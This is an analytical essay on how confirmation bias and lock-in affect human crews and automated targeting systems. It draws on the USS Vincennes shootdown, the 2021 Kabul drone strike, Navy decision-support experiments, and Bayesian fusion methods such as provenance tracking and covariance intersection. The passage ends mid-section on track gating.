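# Confirmation bias and the revision of assumptions in automated targeting

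## The claim that machines need not share this human failing

Automated targeting systems combine sensor data, stored records and written reports to estimate what an object or person on a battlefield is. Some are weapons that choose their own targets, while others recommend targets to a human commander. Both start from an assumption, such as a database entry or a first reading of a radar track, and then receive information that may contradict it. People in that situation tend to hold on too firmly to their first assessment, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In 2010 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots "need not be vulnerable" to the form this bias takes in combat. Judging that claim requires defining the bias and knowing roughly where it could act in a targeting decision.

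### Confirmation bias and lock-in

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence, mostly unwittingly, in ways that favour an existing belief. This doesn't include a prosecutor deliberately arguing one side of a case.

Confirmation bias can affect the search for evidence, its interpretation and its recall. The psychologist Peter Wason showed the effect on search in 1960, when he gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and proposed only triplets that fitted the guess. If the real rule was "any numbers in increasing order", all of those triplets fitted it too. People interpreted the answers correctly but never found out that their guess was wrong, because they hadn't tested any triplets that broke it.

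People misinterpret evidence when they ask how well it fits their own hypothesis but not how well it fits the rival. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. A truck that drives at night fits the hypothesis "enemy supply truck", but if bakers' vans drive at night just as often, the ratio is 1 and the observation does not help distinguish between them. Memory can be biased too, and Nickerson cites experiments by Deanna Kuhn in which people recalled evidence as more consistent with their theories than it was. Software has counterparts to these failings in where the sensors point, how much weight an algorithm gives each input and what the database keeps.

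An observer can start from an expectation without being biased. Suppose nine out of ten trucks on a certain road belong to an army. An observer who sees a blurred truck there and puts the chance that it is military at 90% is using a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. Ignoring the figure would throw away information. Now suppose a clearer image shows markings that are thirty times as likely on a civilian truck as on a military one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, lowers the chance to about 23%. An observer who still says 80% has given the markings too little weight, but was right to start at 90%.

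Lock-in occurs when an estimate no longer moves as far as new evidence warrants, so the first assumption survives. Nickerson describes a mild laboratory case from 1967. People watched coloured chips being drawn from an urn and estimated which of two urns it was. The first thirty chips favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so the evidence ended exactly balanced. The participants still leaned towards the first urn. Confirmation bias is one cause of lock-in, but a machine can have others, such as a database that nobody refreshes or a program that stops searching once a score passes a threshold.

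### From detection to assessment

The stages of a targeting decision are detection, identification, nomination, approval, attack and assessment, though not every system has all of them. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* quotes the US Navy's description of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. The description lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, with no separate step for a person's approval.

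Detecting a truck beside a warehouse already depends on an assumption, because somebody decided where to point the sensors. If old reports call the warehouse an arms store, drones will pass over it more often, and the extra passes will produce more suspicious sightings than at an equally busy warehouse that nobody watches. Observing comparable places would correct for this.

To identify a target, software compares an image or signal with stored examples and returns a class. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and attacks the radar unless the database lists it as friendly. Sharkey and Suchman (2013) point out in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* that this method depends on an accurate database and ignores context, such as whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.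 A second sensor or a sharper picture could change the answer if the system can revise its first one. People often stick with their first answer. In a 1964 experiment, participants who had guessed what a blurred picture showed kept their guess even when the picture had become clear enough for newcomers to recognise it.

Nomination turns the estimate into a target record, a stored entry stating what a site or person is, where it is and why an armed force may attack it. If the software put the probability at 70% and the record says only "military vehicle", nobody who handles the record later will see the uncertainty. At approval, a commander can ask for another source, but a commander who has only the record inherits whatever assumption went into it.

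The truck may leave between approval and attack, or a family may climb into it. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, gives harder cases. A gravely wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look to a robot much like one lying in ambush. A warship that has lost its guns may have the same radar profile as before. In both cases the first identification was right and later became wrong, so lock-in can occur without an initial mistake.

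Assessment, the last step, may correct less than one would expect. A camera image of a burning truck confirms that the weapon hit it but doesn't show whose truck it was. If the strike is then logged as "military vehicle destroyed", the untested assumption that the truck was military goes back into the database as a fact and can support the next nomination.

### Weapons that select and systems that recommend

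A decision-support system analyses data, recommends targets or actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no such person. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), written for the UN Human Rights Council, defined lethal autonomous robots as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For Sparrow, the weapon must also be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This excludes Phalanx, which he regards as merely automatic.

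The boundary between fully autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is less firm than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Detection, identification and much of nomination work in much the same way in both kinds of system. An assumption that becomes fixed at those stages affects both, but a decision-support system puts a person between the wrong nomination and the attack.

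### Arkin's argument

Arkin gives six reasons for thinking that robots may one day behave better in battle than soldiers do. One is that robots need not share the human failing of scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit incoming information to the story they already expect and distort or neglect whatever contradicts it. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He offers no separate argument that robots would avoid this failing, so support for the claim has to come from his other reasons.

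Arkin argues that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud judgment, above all fear. A robot also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, even if it is destroyed as a result. And it could combine more information from more sources before firing, much faster than a person could. A crew that may die in the next minute settles on an explanation early because waiting is dangerous, but a robot would not be under that pressure.

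The point about self-preservation is the most persuasive of these because it changes what is lost by waiting, but it fits his example badly. Even if a machine defending a crewed ship has no need to preserve itself, the sailors can still drown if it waits too long. Faster fusion of ten sources helps only if the system gives due weight to the one that disagrees, and if several of them copy the same mistaken record, their agreement is very little evidence that they are right.

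Arkin supports the comparison with evidence of misconduct by soldiers. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures suggest a low standard of conduct for machines to meet, but they do not measure how readily soldiers give up a mistaken identification.

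Arkin also acknowledges "daunting problems remaining," including the lack of perception software that could discriminate between targets better than people do, especially between combatants and noncombatants.

### What the ethical governor checks

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology did build one part, the "ethical governor", as a prototype in simulation. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty, which the software compares with a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor then works from plain statements, such as that the robot has identified the target, that the target is inside the permitted zone, or that a cemetery is nearby. It blocks the attack if any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies,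 or if no instruction requires the attack. If the attack passes, another routine looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within the limit for that target.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the strike because of the cemetery. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital and an apartment block, and the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might not have spared the people in a nearby taxi. Both times, the drone had identified its target correctly before the governor began. If the drone had mistaken a convoy of aid lorries for army trucks, the governor would have run the same checks and reached the same answer. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information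 from other systems that nobody had yet developed.

The design allowed for revision. Outside intelligence could update the identification, and the prototype recomputed its evidence on every cycle. But its designers had not settled on a method of updating, beyond expecting it to be probabilistic, and resistance to scenario fulfilment would depend on that method. They also suggested that a robot whose certainty fell below the threshold could manoeuvre to increase it, but proposed no second look at a target that had already met the threshold. The robot would therefore search further only when this could lead it to accept a target it would otherwise reject.

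### Lacking the cause and lacking the effect

"Need not be vulnerable" can mean that a machine lacks the human cause of the bias. It can also mean that the machine lacks the effect, so that it revises its estimates as far as the evidence warrants.

Machines do not feel stress, but this tells us little about whether they will avoid the errors that stress causes in people. Sharkey quotes Gordon Johnson, a former Pentagon official, who said that robots are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. The Harpy munition also feels no stress, but it will still attack a radar on a school roof.

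Stress is only one cause of confirmation bias in humans. Nickerson reports that people favour a hypothesis even when they have no personal stake in it, and Wason's participants showed the bias without being in any danger. Nickerson attributes the bias partly to considering only one hypothesis, which amounts to leaving the likelihood ratio out of the calculation. A classifier has no emotions, but its programmer can build in the same omission by having it score how closely an image resembles a tank and not how closely it resembles a tractor.

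A more modest reading of Arkin still holds. Engineers can choose, inspect and replace the rule a program uses to revise its estimates, which nobody can do with a frightened crew. Arkin later wrote something closer to this reading. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he said that robots "can be developed so that they are not vulnerable". That is a design goal, and only a test can show whether a given system meets it. The simulations of the governor could not test this because they took the identification as given.

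### The objection and the reply

Sharkey accepts that some soldiers behave unethically in war but denies that this supports any conclusion about robots. He proposes finding out where soldiers' reasoning fails and improving training, monitoring and accountability. Human Rights Watch (2016) goes further, arguing that telling combatants from civilians often means judging intentions from tone of voice or body language, and that it is not credible to assume engineers will find a way to replicate such judgment.

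Arkin replied to objections of this kind in 2013. He wrote that declaring such systems impossible to build does not make them so, and he saw no fundamental scientific barrier. A robot would not need the full moral faculties of a person. It would only have to do better than human soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, which he expected to happen "but not soon and not easily". Arkin (2015) gave room clearing and operations against snipers as examples, preferred using such systems in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgency, and supported a moratorium until research had settled the question. This is a fair answer to Human Rights Watch, but a much weaker one to Sharkey, who objects that human failure is no evidence that machines will succeed.

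Sparrow concedes to Arkin that machines may reliably distinguish military from civilian objects, perhaps better than people, in restricted settings such as anti-submarine warfare or attacks on tanks. But he disputes using human performance as the benchmark. He argues that a force that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself because others kill three, and that the right standard is arguably perfection when innocent lives are at stake. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin repeats the comparison with soldiers and does not address this objection.

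Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the fact that they are not human. An objection based on lock-in avoids this weakness because it applies to any estimate that fails to change with the evidence, whether a person or a program produced it. Arkin's narrow missions should make wrong first identifications rarer, but they do not determine what a system does after one. Sparrow's list of promising settings includes operations against aircraft in a given geographical area, and the Iranian airliner was in such an area.

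## How human crews and analysts hold on to a first assessment

The shooting down of the Iranian airliner, Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment, is unusually well documented. The ship's computers stored what its radar received, and investigators questioned the crew within weeks, so researchers can compare what the crew reported with the information they had. The US Navy later ran experiments on similar crews, and other researchers tested intelligence analysts on slower problems.

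### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, appeared on its radar after taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and display them to officers in the combat information centre. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an unusual assault around the 4 July weekend. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark had held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and 37 of its sailors died when the aircraft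 attacked. The Vincennes crew first classified Flight 655 as "unidentified assumed hostile".

The first specific evidence came from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, as a civilian flight should. But the petty officer responsible for identification also saw a reply in Mode II, a military setting, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. His equipment picked up replies from one chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had set it to the area of the airfield, so the Mode II reply may have come from another aircraft there. *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (Rochlin, 1990) points out that the ship's systems recorded only the civilian reply, yet people in the room went on reporting Mode II.

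After that, several signs that the aircraft was an airliner failed to change the crew's assessment. Someone leafed through the list of commercial flights and missed Flight 655, which had left late. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody followed it up. The crew sent radio warnings, at first on both the military and the civilian distress frequencies. The airliner did not answer the civilian calls, possibly because they gave a speed that didn't match the pilots' instruments. Rochlin writes that as the crew came to believe the aircraft was an F-14, they called only on the military frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14". An airliner could not receive that frequency, so the calls could no longer prove the crew wrong, much like the triplets that Wason's participants proposed.

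The most serious loss concerned altitude. An attacking aircraft would probably descend, but Flight 655 climbed throughout. Aegis measured the climb correctly, and Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a fairly junior team member, began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed, though Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that they may not have reached this view independently. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) puts the number at five, all looking at separate displays. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned corridor, and killed everyone aboard.

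A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment, and its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. The available evidence was good enough for one crew to get the right answer. Sides was not in the gunfight, though, so Rochlin goes too far in calling the two ships' circumstances precisely the same.

The Vincennes crew's version was also the first to reach the public. Crowe at first described a plane diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry found that the plane had been climbing, at a lower speed, inside the corridor.

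### The Navy's explanation

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. In his account, the coordinator heard the Mode II report, became convinced that an F-14 was coming, and unconsciously made the incoming data fit that belief. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

Crowe thought the errors had mattered little. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also discounted the signs of an airliner, because an attacker could send a civilian code or fly in a civilian corridor as a disguise. This is true, but fighters do these things less often than airliners do, so each sign was still some evidence of an airliner, and several together could have been strong evidence.

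Crowe's defence of Rogers also places the first assumption earlier than Fogarty does. If "assumed hostile" was enough to justify firing, the crew held on to their default assumption about an unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas, and even a calm crew could have started with it.

### Klein's objection

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, doubts that bias explains the incident. Collins (2018), in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, quotes the argument from Klein's book *Sources of Power*. If Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had hit the ship, Klein argues, critics would have accused him of a different bias, ignoring the base rate. In the preceding month, American forces in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 83% were Iranian military aircraft and only 1.3%, or two aircraft, were commercial.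 Klein argues that bias is not an explanation if it can account for either mistake. He also finds it hard to believe that trained sailors distorted unambiguous numbers.

Collins isn't sure that challenged aircraft are the right group to count. Klein's figure also gives the odds that an aircraft was military, not the odds that it was about to attack. About 125 Iranian military aircraft were challenged that month, and even the encounter with the F-14 that worried USS Halsey's crew on 2 July ended with a warning and no shots.

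The figure still helps to distinguish a high starting estimate from a failure to revise one. It puts the starting odds at about 64 to 1 that the aircraft was military rather than commercial. In an illustrative case, a civilian code is four times as likely from an airliner as from a fighter, a position inside the corridor is twice as likely, a steady climb is five times as likely, and the three signs are independent. Together they divide the odds by 40, which leaves 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62% that the aircraft is military. If a false report of descent replaces the climb, and a descent is five times as likely from a fighter as from an airliner, the odds become 40 to 1, or about 98%.

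So Klein is right that Rogers could begin with a strong suspicion without being biased. But the base rate does not account for the lost altitude reading, which in this example makes the difference between near certainty and roughly even odds.

### Ding's account of the software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in how the Navy and its contractor, RCA, developed Aegis. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out themselves from successive readings during battle. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this rate. The project followed the "waterfall" method, in which developers fix the requirements at the start and users don't try the product until the end. Jaffe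 recalled that the Navy discussed the software specification with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

Ding also reports a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which the crew may have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes was tracking the Airbus as number 4474. Sides had entered the same plane as 4131, and Aegis may have switched the Airbus to that number automatically, without alerting anyone. Moments later 4474 belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending.

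If Dotterway is right, the belief in a descent was a sensible inference from bad data. Somebody may instead have mistaken the shrinking range for the altitude. Ding thinks such findings undermine the theory of collective bias. They do weaken it, but they don't explain the repeated reports of Mode II or the lack of interest in the suggestion that the aircraft was an airliner. Expectation may also have determined which errors went uncorrected. A crew that thought it was watching an airliner would probably have queried a sudden dive towards a warship, while a crew expecting an F-14 had little reason to.

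The case is weaker evidence than it seems for Arkin's argument that machines need not share this failing. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but as Crowe noted, nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. It made no first assessment that could be revised, and its automatic renumbering may have caused the worst error of the day. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that, after the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, which addressed the problem whether the displays or the operators were at fault.

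### The Kabul drone strike, 29 August 2021

Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, while the American team behind a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had about eight hours. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and American forces had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed one such car through the day. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the people watching mistook his ordinary errands, such as loading water containers, for preparations for an attack.

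Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported that November. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Once the team had connected the car with the plot, they interpreted what they saw afterwards on that assumption. He recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias in the teams that run such strikes, for instance by giving someone the job of challenging the team's interpretation.

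The diagnosis is hard to check because the Air Force kept the full review classified, and Klein's warning about finding bias after a bad outcome applies here too. Even so, the case suggests that more time alone is not enough to correct a mistaken first assessment. Eight hours of video gave the team much more to interpret, but a man loading containers into a common make of car looks much the same whether he is an aid worker or a bomber. Long observation helps only if it captures something that would look different in the two cases.

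### What the Navy found in its simulators

The Stark and Vincennes incidents led the US Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. In its baseline experiment, which Hutchins and colleagues describe, six pairs of experienced officers played the captain and the tactical action officer of an Aegis cruiser, while other Navy personnel filled the supporting posts. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest and a lot of ambiguous information. On average, the officers took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required and made 14 errors that could have cost lives or caused serious political embarrassment.

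The researchers traced most of these errors to limits of memory and attention. Officers forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, confused track 7003 with track 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, also report biases of judgment. Officers carried an initial threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information, and they judged aircraft by unrelated information, such as old intelligence or the behaviour of similar aircraft. Morrison and colleagues don't count how often this happened, so we know from the baseline tests that experienced crews show lock-in, but we don't know how common it is.

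Crews may hold on to a first assessment because they usually reach it by matching patterns. In a study of 14 real incidents, Aegis officers matched what they saw to a pattern they remembered in about 87% of their judgments about what was going on. In the rest, they built a story to explain incomplete or contradictory facts. Matching is fast and often works well, but an officer who stops at the first good match hasn't considered how likely the same evidence would be under another explanation, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio.

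### A display that lists the counter-evidence

The TADMUS researchers then built a prototype display to run beside the existing equipment. They wanted it to organise the data and leave the decisions to the officers. Much of the display was meant to reduce how much the officers had to remember. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a side-on plot replayed its movements so far.

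One module, Basis for Assessment, dealt with bias. For any aircraft, it listed the evidence for the current assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. The officer could then call up the same lists for a rival assessment. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the module was designed this way because people tend to form a few hypotheses from early data and find it hard to add others, even when later data contradict the ones they have. The assumptions were listed to prompt further checks. If classing an aircraft as a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, the commander could send a friendly aircraft to look. On the Vincennes, such a module could have listed the civilian code, the corridor and the climb together as evidence against the crew's assessment.

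Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the prototype added. The order varied between teams so that practice would not favour either condition. At set moments the researchers asked which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the prototype early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, though they issued about as many warnings as without it.

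The experiment could not show that listing counter-evidence cures the bias, because the researchers lacked the resources to assess the modules separately. The officers rated Basis for Assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but it was in the lower half of the display, and they mostly used the upper half.

The two main measures also did not record whether anyone changed their mind. One was picking out the critical contacts early, which is largely a matter of attention. The other was prompt defence, which is right against a real threat, but a crew that has mistaken an airliner for a fighter will also defend itself promptly. To measure revision directly, the researchers would have needed to record a crew's estimate of a contact before and after the evidence began to favour a different identification.

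The programme's final experiment had the same gap. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight teams that had the display and training in decision-making and teamwork with eight that had neither. They chose to measure the speed and accuracy of the response, the ranking of threats, teamwork and workload.

### Analysts and competing hypotheses

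Research on intelligence analysts comes closer to measuring revision itself. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, in which pairs of US Army analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would use for an attack. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes and nine were neutral, so the evidence stayed balanced. The analysts' confidence in their first choice still tended to rise. They usually recognised when a report contradicted that choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

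The best-known remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, marks how far each item supports or contradicts each hypothesis, and concentrates on the contradictions. In principle, this makes the analyst compare how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, which people tend not to do.

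Cheikes and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE tested ACH on 24 volunteers, half of whom had experience as intelligence analysts. The volunteers judged what had caused an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible explanations were a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage by a gun captain. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers arranged the evidence so that it favoured ramming and sabotage at first but friction overall. Twelve participants filled in an ACH table as they read, and the other twelve rated the evidence only at the end.

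Both groups still gave ramming the most points after the last round. The points given to friction rose from 23 to 32 in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers considered this weak evidence because it depended on their own view of how strong each item was.

The results on how people weighed the evidence were clearer. Of participants' 984 ratings of items that bore on a hypothesis, only 14 went in the opposite direction to the researchers' own. But the more confident participants were in an explanation after one round, the more support for it they found in the next, with a combined correlation of 0.31. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation was 0.77 without Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without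 ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These subgroups had only five to seven members each, and the researchers had not recruited people for this comparison. The correlation could also arise without bias, because someone who consistently trusts psychological evidence will favour sabotage after the first round and then rate the psychological evidence in the second round highly.

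Other tests of ACH have been no more encouraging. A 1999 experiment by Folker found that it helped analysts with one problem but not with another. In Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, analysts trained in ACH were slightly less accurate than untrained colleagues who used whatever method they liked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias. Accuracy in the 2018 study did improve substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaged them across analysts.

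### The baseline for a machine

This evidence does not provide a single human error rate that a machine would have to beat. The Navy and MITRE experiments did not fix how probable each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, so it is impossible to calculate what a perfect reasoner would have concluded or how far short people fell. Experiments with urns and coloured chips do allow that calculation, but the task is very different from interpreting radar tracks.

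The analyst studies indicate that people generally notice when evidence contradicts their first assessment but give it too little weight. Software that only flags contradictory evidence would therefore do what analysts already do fairly well. To improve on them, it would have to change its estimate by about the right amount. The Army experiment suggests that, at a minimum, its confidence in the first hypothesis should not rise when the new evidence is evenly balanced.

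Any comparison between a machine and a human crew also depends on which crew is chosen. The Vincennes crew on its worst day is a low standard, because the crew of Sides identified the same aircraft correctly and the TADMUS teams performed better with a better display. A fair trial would give the human crew the same sensor data as the machine, along with an altitude arrow and a list of the counter-evidence. Otherwise the machine might do better only because the crew had a bad display.

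## How a machine revises an estimate, and how the revision fails

The army analysts in the 1989 experiment noticed contrary reports but gave them too little weight. A program weighs evidence by formula, so anyone who knows the formula can check whether its estimate moves by the correct amount, which comes from Bayes' rule. Much of the software that tracks objects and combines reports departs from the rule, usually to save computing time or to keep out false readings. Some of these departures cause the software to keep its first assumption after the evidence has turned against it.

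### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.95 means 19 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a system gives a site a probability of 0.95 of being military. Three reports then come in, each four times as likely if the site is civilian. They are independent, meaning that for a site of a given kind, one report makes the others neither more nor less likely. Each report divides the odds by 4, so together they divide them by 64. That leaves odds of about 0.3 to 1, or a probability of about 0.23. The same three reports do much less to a higher starting figure:

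| Starting probability | After one report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The site that started with a 0.999 probability of being military still looks military after the contrary reports, though two more would bring the estimate just below one half. This isn't lock-in if earlier evidence justified the 0.999. If that figure came from a mistake, however, the contrary reports first have to offset confidence that no evidence supported.

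A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which no finite likelihood ratio can reduce. Statisticians therefore advise against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement that isn't logically true or false. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A program can break the rule by accident, for instance by rounding 0.99999 up to 1. Capping the stored probability slightly below 1 prevents this and has almost no downside.

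Multiplication also gives the same result in any order. If a program's final estimate for an unchanged site depends on which report arrived first, as people's estimates did in the urn experiment, the program is not following Bayes' rule.

### One report counted several times

In this example, the odds that a site is military start out even. An informant then reports that it is military, and such a report is five times as likely when the site is military as when it is not. The odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. But the report may reach the system three times: directly, in a daily summary, and through an ally's database. If the software treats the copies as three independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 5 each time, and they become 125 to 1, a probability of 0.99. In general, counting n copies as independent reports turns a likelihood ratio of L into L to the power n.

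An inflated estimate takes more contrary evidence to overturn. The three reports from the first example should lower the estimate from 0.83 to 0.07. Starting from 0.99 instead, they lower it only to 0.66, so the system still classifies the site as military.

Engineers call this double counting "data incest", a term *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) applies to sensor networks. It can happen even without careless copying. If post A sends its estimate to post B, B passes a combined estimate to C, and C passes one back to A, then A receives its own estimate as if it were new evidence. *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015) attributes the problem to loops of this kind. Programmers also assume independence for convenience. Robot software commonly treats the beams of a laser scanner as independent even though neighbouring beams may hit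 the same object, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026). This simplifies the calculation and works well in many settings, but a targeting system may have only one informant, whereas a robot can usually scan a wall again.

The most direct remedy is to track provenance. The software gives each original observation an identifier, attaches it to every estimate that uses the observation, and counts each observation only once. It can also correct for partial overlap. Suppose two posts each hold odds of 10 to 1, and both have used the same report with a ratio of 5. Multiplying their odds gives 100 to 1, which counts that report twice, so the software divides by 5 and gets 20 to 1.

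Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, note that tracking how errors are related across a network requires either central computation or reliable communication between all the nodes. When an enemy is jamming a force's radio links, the force may have neither. The tracking also fails whenever somebody writes a summary without listing its sources.

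Covariance intersection is a remedy for cases where nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. It works on the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. For two estimates with variances A and B, the combined variance V comes from

1/V = w/A + (1 − w)/B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make V as small as possible. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives a small example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them properly gives a variance of 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, nobody has learned anything new and 0.5 is too optimistic. Covariance intersection gives 1 in both cases.

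The lecture note *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explains that the method is conservative, meaning that the error it states is never smaller than the real one, whatever the overlap. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that the method gives the tightest such bound for two estimates, though not necessarily for three or more. Trumpf and colleagues extended the proof to estimates that each cover only part of the quantity. But the guarantee assumes that no input variance is understated. If one sensor's stated error is already too small, the method carries that mistake into its result.

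A generalised version works for probabilities of any kind, including the probability that a site is military. With equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of the odds, so three copies of a 5 to 1 report correctly give 5 to 1. The drawback is that three independent reports of 5 to 1 also give 5 to 1. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all sources as fully correlated.

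In targeting, pessimism about error can keep a wrong first assumption in place. If the software pools the three contrary reports in this way, they count as one, and the estimate for the site falls from 0.95 to only 0.83, compared with 0.23 under full multiplication. A cautious designer should therefore use pooling where copying is likely and full multiplication for evidence with a known, separate origin, such as a drone's own camera.

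### Measurements outside the gate

Software has to keep track of which object an identification belongs to. If a tracker loses an army truck and starts following a bus, the label "military" moves to the bus. An error in estimating position can therefore cause a misidentification.

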